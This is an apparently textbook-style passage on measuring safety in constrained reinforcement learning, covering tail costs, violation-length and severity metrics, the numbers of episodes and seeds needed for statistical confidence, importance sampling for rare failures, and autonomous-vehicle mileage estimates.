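Most benchmark papers report only the average cost, so for years nobody knew how bad the worst episodes of standard algorithms were. Tetteh and Fleming measured this in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, using the same procedure for five algorithms on three navigation tasks. The algorithms were PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, which adds the adjustable penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a training method that reuses stored experience. They called a final policy tail-safe if its tail cost over 100 episodes was within the budget of 25.

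On PointGoal1, in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, the results were as follows.

| Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost as a multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
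| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |

CPO is the only algorithm whose mean cost is within budget, but its tail cost is higher than that of three of the four algorithms that are over budget. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian have almost the same mean cost, but PPO-Lagrangian's tail cost is 70% higher and its return is less than half that of FOCOPS.

On the other two tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, tail costs ranged from 246 to 455, or 9.8 to 18.2 times the budget, and no algorithm had a return above 11.1. None of the nine combinations of algorithm and task was tail-safe. Only CPO on PointGoal1 was safe on average, so it is the only result that fits the paper's title.

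The worst navigation episodes resemble those of policy B. Tetteh and Fleming tracked how cost built up in 40 episodes of each task, using policies from another algorithm, OQ-SAC. In the navigation episodes with the highest cost, the robot collected cost over a large part of the episode.

### Attempts to bring the tail within budget

A designer who sees such a tail would probably tighten the constraint or apply it to the tail directly. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs that did this in four ways, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

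- In 13 runs, a network predicted whether the agent was heading for a violation. The algorithm used the prediction to set the penalty, or to switch from earning reward to avoiding danger.
- In 4 runs, the agent observed how much of its budget was left, and received a penalty instead of reward once it had overspent.
- In 12 runs, SAC-Lagrangian adjusted its penalty weight based on the tail of the ten latest training episodes, not their average. One version used the tail cost at 10%, which for ten episodes is just the cost of the single worst one.
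- In 9 runs, a network predicted a range of possible future costs for each action, and the policy was penalized for the highest of them.

All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell toward zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the runs that acted on tail cost or predicted it had tail costs between 200 and 420 and returns near zero.

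This is strong evidence that these methods, as trained, could not control the tail, but weaker evidence that the tail can't be controlled. Each of the 38 runs used a single seed, and the conclusion about PointGoal1 rests on 17 policies with comparable measurements after training, one of them unconstrained. Tail-safe policies presumably exist on PointGoal1, since a robot that never left its starting position would incur no cost, but the training runs lost their return without finding one.

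### Locomotion and navigation

The same researchers found a very different pattern in locomotion, where a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They compared SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with OQ-SAC, which penalizes high predicted tail costs and tries actions that might be better than its current estimates suggest. Most results are averages over three seeds.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: tail cost | SAC-Lag.: return | SAC-Lag.: tail cost | PPO-Lag.: return | PPO-Lag.: tail cost |
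|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

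At least one method reached a low tail cost with a substantial return on the four running tasks, but none came close to doing so on the four navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming count a method as safe only if every seed is tail-safe, so PPO-Lagrangian fails on Hopper and Ant even though its averages of 18 and 15 are within budget. OQ-SAC passes on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, but fails on Walker2d because one of five seeds had a tail cost of 28.3.

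On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, within budget, and a tail cost of 204. The paper gives the ratio of tail cost to mean cost as 10.2, slightly above the mathematical maximum of 10, so the mean must have been rounded. Nearly all the cost of these policies therefore came from the worst tenth of their episodes.

The success in locomotion didn't require OQ-SAC or a tail penalty. A version that penalized predicted average cost was also tail-safe on every seed on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on both tasks when it trained with a stricter budget of 5 or 10, as was PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, though these comparisons used one seed each. WCSAC, which is designed to limit CVaR, had a tail cost of 180 on Hopper. Methods that optimize the tail during training can still have high tail costs afterward, partly because they optimize predicted, discounted costs.

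Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns. The proposed condition nearly restates what success means, so it explains little by itself. The tasks may differ because navigation hazards lie where the robot needs to go, whereas a running robot can slow down anywhere.

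They tested the effect of hazards by varying their number on PointGoal1, with OQ-SAC and a single seed.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail cost mostly rises with the number of hazards, but the policy trained with two hazards is an exception. It exceeded the budget less often than the policy trained with one hazard, in 6 episodes rather than 10, yet its tail cost was almost three times as high. Those 6 episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

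None of the hazard counts tested produced a tail-safe policy, so the test couldn't show at what count control of the tail fails. The authors acknowledge other limits. Most results use three seeds, and each tail estimate averages only ten episodes. The tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of how its costs arise.

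### The longest unsafe stretch

CVaR compares episodes by their total cost, which doesn't show how the unsafe steps are arranged within an episode. Thirty separate one-step grazes and one 30-step stay in a hazard zone both cost 30. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure from 2024, separates them. For each episode $\tau$ with $T$ steps, it uses the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, divided by the length of the episode:

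$$m(\tau) = \frac{\text{longest run of unsafe steps in } \tau}{T}, \qquad \mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}[m(\tau)].$$

In a 1,000-step episode, $m$ is 0.001 for the grazes and 0.03 for the long stay. EMCC is based on the assumption that harm gets worse the longer it continues, which is reasonable for overheating or for a robot stuck in a dangerous place.

EMCC is designed to measure safety during training. The paper that introduced it reports separate values for the first, middle and last third of training, and these seem to average only the worst 10% of episodes. Some of the values are too high to be averages over all episodes. For example, CPO's values on one task were 0.57, 0.35 and 0.29, but only about 5% of its training steps were unsafe.

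One study tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on four versions of its own task, Circle2D, in which an agent has to get past a forbidden region. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC had much longer unbroken violations. On a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a robot circles a point, SAC-Lagrangian had twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.33 against 0.17, but a lower EMCC in the last third of training, 0.21 against 0.58.

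Dividing by episode length also keeps episodes from appearing safer just because they end early. When a one-legged robot learned to hop under a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episodic costs early in training than SAC-LB, a method that replaces the adjustable penalty with a smoothed barrier. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were also much shorter. Its EMCC in the first third of training was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB, so its worst episodes were unsafe for a larger share of their length.

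EMCC can also give a good score to a policy that breaks the constraint every time. On three versions of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian drove straight through the forbidden region, and its final policies had an average cost of about 9 against a limit of 5. Late in training, it still had the lowest EMCC, or tied for the lowest, because a straight path through the region is short. EMCC's inventors recommend reading it next to the curve of average cost, which exposes this problem.

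EMCC doesn't seem to have become a standard measure. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues chose cumulative excess to measure harm during training. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports the average number of unsafe steps per episode, because counting unsafe episodes treats a brief violation the same as a long one. Unlike EMCC, that average can't distinguish thirty brief contacts from one long contact, because it combines separate violations.

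### Weighting harm by severity

When the cost of each step is either 0 or 1, measures of the worst episodes don't reflect severity, and neither do the mean or the violation rates. CVaR is calculated from the episodes with the most unsafe steps, so an episode with thirty grazes would count as worse than one with a fatal crash that lasts one step.

Some measures use the size of a violation as well as its duration. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates treatment policies on simulated patients whose blood lactate should stay below 4 mmol/L. It reports the time spent at or above this threshold, the peak level, and the excess summed over time:

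$$\text{integrated excess} = \int_0^T \max\big(0,\ \text{lactate}(t) - 4\big)\,dt.$$

Suppose the safe limit is 4, and one patient has a level of 5 for ten hours while another has a level of 14 for one hour. Both are otherwise within the limit, so the integrated excess is 10 for each. The first patient spends ten times as long above the limit, but the second has a far higher peak. If a brief extreme level does more damage than a long mild one, the peak is the only one of these three measures that correctly ranks the second patient as worse.

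Different kinds of harm have different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, built one for robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each safety rule has a limit and a level that counts as severe, and the severity of a violation is

$$\text{severity} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{amount over the limit}}{\text{severe level} - \text{limit}}\right).$$

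The limit for contact force is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400. A contact of 201 newtons has a severity of 0.005 and one of 500 newtons has a severity of 1, but a yes-or-no rule counts them the same. The Violation Severity Index averages the worst severity in each episode over all episodes, counting safe episodes as zero, so it equals the share of unsafe episodes times the average worst severity in those episodes.

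The severity index can rank two models in the opposite order from their violation rates. Among 18 models tested on tabletop tasks, GR00T-N1.7 was unsafe in 28.0% of episodes and OpenVLA-7B in 22.6%. But OpenVLA-7B had the third-worst severity index, 0.174, while GR00T-N1.7's was lower. Dividing the index by the share of unsafe episodes gives an average severity of about 0.77 for OpenVLA-7B's violations and at most 0.62 for GR00T-N1.7's.

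Severity scores depend heavily on the choice of scale. Fan and colleagues set the severe level for force at twice the limit, a ratio they borrowed from a standard for contact between people and robots and describe as a rule of thumb. They also warn that equal scores under different rules don't mean equal harm. Because severity is capped, an impact of 5,000 newtons scores the same as one of 400. The index is also an average over episodes, so one episode with a severity of 1 and 99 safe ones give the same result as 100 episodes with a severity of 0.01.

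### Which measures track catastrophe

The table below applies the measures to three patterns of harm, each over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. One robot grazes obstacles 30 separate times in every episode. Another behaves like policy B and spends 300 consecutive steps in a hazard zone in each of five episodes. The last is safe except for one fatal crash on the final step of one episode. In the severity-weighted rows, the crash has a cost of 10,000 and every other unsafe step has a cost of 1.

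| Measure | Frequent grazes | Rare long intrusions | One fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 30 | 15 | 0.01 |
| Episode violation rate | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| Over-budget rate (*d* = 25) | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| VaR at 10% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail cost (CVaR at 10%) | 30 | 150 | 0.1 |
| Maximum cost | 30 | 300 | 1 |
| EMCC, worst 10% of episodes | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |
| Severity-weighted mean cost | 30 | 15 | 100 |
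| Severity-weighted tail cost | 30 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Severity-weighted maximum | 30 | 300 | 10,000 |

Mean cost and the violation rates respond mainly to frequent harm. CVaR, the maximum and EMCC respond to rare episodes with a lot of unsafe time. With 0-or-1 costs, none of these measures ranks the robot that crashed as the most dangerous, and most rank it as the safest.

Severity weights correct the ranking only if they are large enough. The crash counts as the worst of the three patterns by weighted mean if its weight is above 3,000. A weight of 1,500 is enough by weighted tail cost, and 300 is enough by weighted maximum. Combining severity weights with a tail measure therefore makes the ranking depend less on the exact weight, which helps a designer who is unsure how many grazes equal a crash.

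A separate rate for fatal crashes needs no weights and is the most direct measure of catastrophe, but these crashes may be too rare to appear in a normal evaluation.

A measure named for catastrophes may reflect only how long the agent was unsafe. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, define the catastrophe rate of a driving policy as the share of episodes with a cumulative cost above $4d$, or 100. This is an over-budget rate with a higher threshold. If each step of contact costs 1, it includes an episode in which a car scrapes along a barrier for 101 steps but not one in which a single impact destroys the car.

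### Whether tail criteria make agents useless

A common objection to judging agents by their worst episodes is that they will become too cautious to do anything. Jiang and colleagues give a small example of how stricter constraints can reduce return. An agent chooses among three routes under a cost limit of 4. Two routes have a return of 8 and a cost of 5, while the third has a return of 3 and a cost of 3, so only the third stays within the limit.

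If the limit applies to the mean cost, the agent can take a high-cost route half of the time and earn 5.5 on average. If it applies to the tail cost at 10%, the agent can take such a route only 5% of the time and earns 3.25. If it applies to every episode, the agent must always take the low-cost route and earns 3. Jiang and colleagues judged this last policy too conservative after comparing it with one that had to take each route at least 10% of the time, which earned 4 and kept the mean cost within the limit. Whether the stricter policy is too conservative depends on what happens when the cost exceeds 4. If the vehicle runs out of fuel and strands its passengers, giving up some return is reasonable.

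Experiments also show that a policy can be safe but perform poorly. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that a cost limit of 0 led to very few failures but worse performance, so its main experiments used a limit of 0.1. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion experiments, WCSAC was tail-safe with the four-legged Ant, but its return was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC.

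OQ-SAC's result is also the best evidence against the objection. OQ-SAC and WCSAC met the same tail criterion on the same task, so the criterion alone didn't make WCSAC's policy useless. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a tail cost of 0 and a return only 12% below that of SAC-Lagrangian, whose tail cost was 597.

The navigation results support the objection less than they first seem to. Return collapsed whenever the researchers tightened the constraint, but the agents didn't become safe in exchange, since their tail costs remained at least five times the budget. Short training may be part of the reason. Tetteh and Fleming trained for at most a million steps, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that performance on PointGoal improved substantially with 3 million. With that training, one of its methods had a return of 18.1 at a mean cost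 of 23.3. On the harder CarButton task, returns stayed close to zero even with the extra training. Mean costs don't show whether longer training also brings tail costs within budget, so it remains unclear whether a policy can have both a high return and a safe tail on these tasks.

Inactivity can improve any measure of cost, not only tail measures. In the driving study, a new training signal lowered the catastrophe rate in the densest traffic from 31.6% to 19.4%, but the share of episodes with no cost and very little return rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from cars that barely drove. To help detect inactivity, *SafeManip* also reports how many of a task's safety rules came into play in each episode. For example, a robot arm that stalls before picking up an object can't break a rule against dropping it, and a low number shows that the arm was never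 in a position to do so.

For navigation, Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting how often episodes are safe and how much return the safe ones earn. Both numbers are needed to judge the policy trained with two hazards, which was within budget in 94% of episodes, more than any other policy in that test, but had an average return of −0.4 in those episodes.

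## How many episodes and training runs a safety claim needs

A reported cost can be wrong because the researcher ran a policy for too few episodes, or because the researcher trained too few policies. With $S$ seeds and $N$ evaluation episodes for each final policy, the variance of the overall average cost is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S\,N},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of true average cost between policies from different seeds, and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ is the standard deviation of cost between episodes of the same policy. Running more episodes shrinks only the part that contains $N$. Someone who wants to deploy one particular policy needs enough episodes of that policy. Someone who claims that an algorithm produces safe policies also needs enough seeds.

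### Too few episodes

Suppose each episode of policy B has a 5% chance of being bad and costing 300, and otherwise costs 0, so the true average cost is 15. If a researcher runs ten episodes, there is a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) that none are bad and the reported cost is 0. There is a 32% chance that exactly one is bad, which makes the reported cost 30, over the budget of 25. With two or more bad episodes, the reported cost is at least 60, so ten episodes can never give the correct average.

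The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is $\sigma_{\text{episode}}/\sqrt{N}$. For B,

$$\sigma_{\text{episode}} = 300\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 65.4,$$

so the standard error is about 6.5 with 100 episodes. Even an estimate of exactly 15 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28, which includes the budget. About 6% of such evaluations would put B over budget by bad luck. Reducing the standard error to 1 takes nearly 4,300 episodes.

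Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode, so one episode is enough to find its average. But the researcher doesn't know in advance whether a policy resembles A or B, and has to estimate both the average and the spread from the same episodes. In the 60% of ten-episode evaluations where B has no bad episode, the estimated standard error is also 0, even though the estimated average is wrong.

### What a clean record proves

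A different calculation applies when there are no violations at all. If the true episode violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is still about 3%. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate, at most 5% of evaluations produce a bound below it.

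| Episodes | Chance that B has no bad episode | Standard error of B's average cost | Upper bound on the violation rate if every episode is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 20.7 | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14.6 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6.5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 2.1 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.7 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | Almost 0 | 0.4 | 0.01% |

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to records with some violations. For $k$ violations in $n$ episodes, it is the true violation rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer violations is 5%. Five violations in 100 episodes give an upper bound of about 10%. If B's true rate were 10%, its average cost would be 30, which would break the constraint.

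GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *CORE-RL* to decide whether a buyer should accept a policy whose workings the vendor keeps secret. They ran policies from four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 10,000 episodes per test condition. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its cost exceeds 100, four times the limit used to train the Lagrangian methods. A policy passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

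TRPO-Lagrangian's policy for the four-legged Ant never exceeded the cost limit in 10,000 episodes, which put an upper bound of 0.04% on its violation rate. A single test at 90% confidence would have given a bound of 0.02%, but the 90% had to cover nine noise settings at once, so each setting was tested at a higher confidence level. On a task with a wheeled robot, the same algorithm's policy exceeded the limit in 4.60% of episodes and was rejected because its upper bound, 5.10%, was too high. It would have passed with the same violation rate over about 16,000 episodes.

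The bound holds only for episodes like those in the test, and running more of them can't show how often the policy fails under other conditions. On PointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian's policy failed in 2.87% of normal episodes. When GS and colleagues added 10% random noise to its actions, the failure rate barely changed, but when they also added 10% noise to its observations, the rate rose to 68%.

### Guarantees for averages and tails

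Average cost is harder to bound than a violation rate, because one unseen episode can be extremely expensive. If one episode in 100 costs 1,000, it adds 10 to the average, yet a sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of missing it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that allows for this. If every episodic cost lies between 0 and $b$, then with 95% confidence

$$J_C(\pi) \le \hat J_C + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}.$$

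With 1,000-step episodes and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, $b$ is 1,000, and 100 episodes give a margin of 122. Showing that a policy with a measured average cost of 15 is within a budget of 25 takes about 15,000 episodes. The usual interval based on the standard error would need only about 165 for policy B, but it relies on the sampled episodes to reflect how high the cost of a bad episode can be.

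These guarantees can be too loose to be useful. GS and colleagues apply the same inequality to return. In one test, PPO had an average return of 26.45 over 10,000 episodes, but the guaranteed minimum was −273.54. The gap of 300 implies that they allowed for returns across a range of about 20,000, far wider than the robot's returns were likely to span.

Tail cost needs more data than the average because most episodes contribute nothing to it except to mark where the tail begins. For large samples, the standard error of the tail cost is approximately

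$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{N}}\;\mathrm{SD}\big[\max(0,\ C - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\big],$$

where SD stands for standard deviation. B's VaR at 10% is 0, so this is ten times the standard error of its average cost: about 65 with 100 episodes, around a true tail cost of 150. Getting it down to 6.5 takes 10,000 episodes.

With very few episodes, the estimate also tends to be too low. The tail cost of ten episodes is the highest cost among them, which for B is 0 in 60% of samples and 300 in the rest, so the estimate averages 120 instead of the true 150. A training method that adjusts its penalty using the tail cost of the last ten episodes would get similarly erratic estimates from a policy like B.

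This uncertainty matters little for the navigation results of Tetteh and Fleming, where tail costs of 110 to 455 are far above the budget, but it matters more near the budget. The Walker2d policy with a tail cost of 28.3 would have passed if one of its ten worst episodes had cost 33 less. Low measurements are also uncertain. If a policy has zero cost in 100 episodes, up to 3% of its episodes could still be bad, and if those cost 1,000 each, its true tail cost would be about 295. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely after 100 safe episodes, but they can't rule it out.

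### Too few seeds

The zero-failure bound applies to seeds as well as episodes. If three training runs all produce safe policies, the share of runs that would produce an unsafe one could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With ten safe runs the upper bound is 26%, and 59 are needed to bring it below 5%. Tetteh and Fleming require every seed to be tail-safe, but they mostly used three seeds, so meeting that requirement leaves the bound at 63%.

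Evaluating each policy for longer can't make up for too few training runs. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and task, so their 10,000 episodes are good evidence about that policy but very weak evidence about the algorithm. That is the right choice for a buyer testing a finished product, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dismisses a result from one seed as "an anecdote" when the goal is to compare algorithms.

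To measure how much extra seeds help, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight algorithms in CRAX, including plain PPO, with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks. For each number of seeds, they calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged it over algorithms and over return and cost.

| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval, as a share of the mean |
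|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The intervals narrowed slowly beyond five seeds. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten for their main results, which gave half-widths of about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle and about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

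On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results, while the full set varied more. A researcher who stopped at three would have seen no sign of a problem. If one run in five goes badly wrong, there is a 51% chance that a set of three runs will include no bad ones.

The percentages combine return and cost, so they don't show how uncertain cost alone is, but they are large enough to cast doubt on close results. On Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian counted as safe at a cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS as unsafe at 25.1. A half-width of 5% would be about 1.25, more than ten times the 0.1 between either cost and the budget of 25. Reducing the half-width to 0.1 would take more than a thousand seeds.

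### Bootstrap intervals and interquartile means

Many papers calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which uses the observed results as a stand-in for all the results that could have occurred. The method draws $S$ results at random from the $S$ seeds, allowing repeats, and averages them. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the 95% confidence interval.

The five seeds in the earlier example, with costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 80, have an average cost of 24. The bootstrap interval runs from 10 to 52. An interval based on Student's t distribution, the traditional choice for small samples, runs from −15 to 63, although cost can't be negative. The bootstrap avoids negative values because it only reuses observed costs, but it can therefore miss variation that the sample doesn't show. If the fifth seed had also had a cost of 10, the bootstrap interval would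 have had zero width.

The standard reference for these methods is by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, and then drew small samples from those runs to see how far the published comparisons could be trusted. Pinning down the median score took 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used three or five. They recommended three tools:

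- The **stratified bootstrap** resamples the runs of each task separately and then combines the tasks, which gives it more data than a single task would.
- A **performance profile** is a graph of the share of runs that score above each possible threshold, so it shows the whole spread of results.
- The **interquartile mean**, the average of the middle half of the runs, is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean, and its intervals are much narrower than the median's.

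In their tests, the bootstrap intervals were reliable with ten runs, but with three they were too narrow and missed the true value more than 5% of the time. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default, but warns that it needs more data to give tight intervals and suggests Student's t when the distribution of results allows it.

Safe reinforcement learning papers have begun to apply these tools to harm as well as return. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports interquartile means and stratified bootstrap intervals for the total number of falls, using ten seeds. The intervals overlap for two of the leads in its main comparison, including CPO's lead for fewest falls with the Ant robot, and the paper calls those leads nominal. It also reports the average number of falls before a method reaches a set level of success. This average covers only the seeds that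 reached that level, so the paper gives the number of those seeds beside it.

A narrow interval around an interquartile mean of cost can still leave out the worst runs. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* handles this well by reporting the share of safe episodes, the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst seed alongside interquartile means with 95% intervals over ten seeds. It uses ten episodes to choose a checkpoint for each seed and 1,000 new ones to evaluate it. Ten episodes are too few to choose reliably between policies like B, but the separate evaluation keeps lucky choices from distorting the reported numbers.

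### Finding rare failures faster

Random testing takes a very large number of episodes when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) tested simulated humanoids whose task was to stand without falling. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 random episodes, more than it took to train the agent.

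To speed this up, they trained a network to predict the chance of a fall from each starting pose. The final agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. This assumes that the earlier versions and the final one fall for similar reasons.

The simplest use of the predictor is to search for a failure. The tester draws many starting poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent falls. This took 33 episodes for the median humanoid agent. In a driving simulator, finding a collision with a wall took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000. An alternative that doesn't need the predictor is to retry the starting poses that led to falls during training. That took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid agent, but it found no falls for one of the five agents because that agent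 had learned to handle those poses.

A search like this can only find failures, each of which proves that the agent can fail and gives engineers a case to study. The share of searched episodes that fail is not the agent's failure rate, since the tester deliberately picked dangerous starting points. A search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the rate either, because the predictor may have missed the dangerous poses.

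Importance sampling uses the same predictor to estimate the rate. The tester still favors risky starting conditions but corrects for having done so:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,F_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting condition of episode $i$, $P$ is its probability in normal use, $Q$ is its probability in the test, and $F_i$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of layouts contain a trap, the robot crashes in 10% of those, and it never crashes elsewhere. The true crash rate is 0.1%. A tester who uses trap layouts in 50 of 100 episodes will see about five crashes. Trap layouts are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each crash counts as 0.02 of a crash, and the estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.1%. Random testing would need over 5,000 episodes for the same precision.

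Uesato and colleagues found a similar reduction in episodes. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. With importance sampling, they chose a version that was more than three times as reliable.

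The estimate is correct on average as long as the test gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the predictor misses some failures. Suppose another 0.1% of layouts always cause a crash and the predictor misses them, so the true crash rate is 0.2%. In 95% of tests, none of those layouts appears among the 100 episodes, and the estimate stays near 0.1%. In the other 5%, one appears, counts as nearly two crashes, and raises the estimate to about 2%, ten times the true rate.

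Importance sampling also requires the tester to know how often each starting condition occurs in normal use, which a simulator's designer can look up. GS and colleagues measured a 68% failure rate under heavy noise without correcting for these frequencies, so their result shows that the policy is fragile but not how often it would fail in normal use.

### Road driving

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive on the road to prove their safety. According to the figures in the report, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

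Under the zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

That assumes a perfect record. Once failures occur, the precision of the estimated rate depends on how many of them the tester has counted. To know the rate to within a fraction $\delta$, with 95% confidence, the tester needs about

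$$\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

failures. For a precision of 20%, this is 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. By the same formula, estimating policy B's 5% rate of bad episodes to within 20% takes about 1,900 episodes, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes nearly a million.

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. The absence of deaths was almost no evidence of safety, because only 0.014 deaths would be expected over that distance at the human rate. A fleet a hundred times as deadly would still have had a 24% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish how often such vehicles kill people, and that developers also need other methods.

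Less severe events are much easier to measure. Over 100 million miles, a fleet that matched human drivers would have a 34% chance of causing no deaths, so having no deaths would be only weak evidence of safety. The same fleet would be expected to cause 77 reported injuries, and a fleet that caused half that many would be clearly safer by that measure. Concluding that the safer fleet also causes fewer deaths requires assuming that its crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers. That assumption would be false for an automated car that avoids most minor collisions but sometimes fails to brake at full speed.

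## Tradeoff curves between return and cost

When one policy has both higher return and higher cost than another, researchers may be unable to say which is better, even after running enough episodes and seeds to measure both quantities precisely. A cost budget settles some of these comparisons by ruling out every policy whose cost exceeds it. When people disagree about the budget, or users need different ones, researchers can plot return against cost for many policies and compare the curves.

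### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy dominates another if its return is at least as high, its cost is at least as low, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Someone who cares only about return and cost has no reason to pick a dominated policy, but dominance doesn't rank the policies on the front against each other.

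In the example with three policies, B has a higher return than A (18 versus 15) and a lower mean cost (15 versus 20), so B dominates A. C has the highest return, 20, and the highest mean cost, 30. Neither B nor C dominates the other, so the front is B and C. The front changes if the cost axis shows tail cost instead. B's tail cost is 150 and C's is 30, so C now dominates B. A has the lowest tail cost, 20, so the front is A and C.

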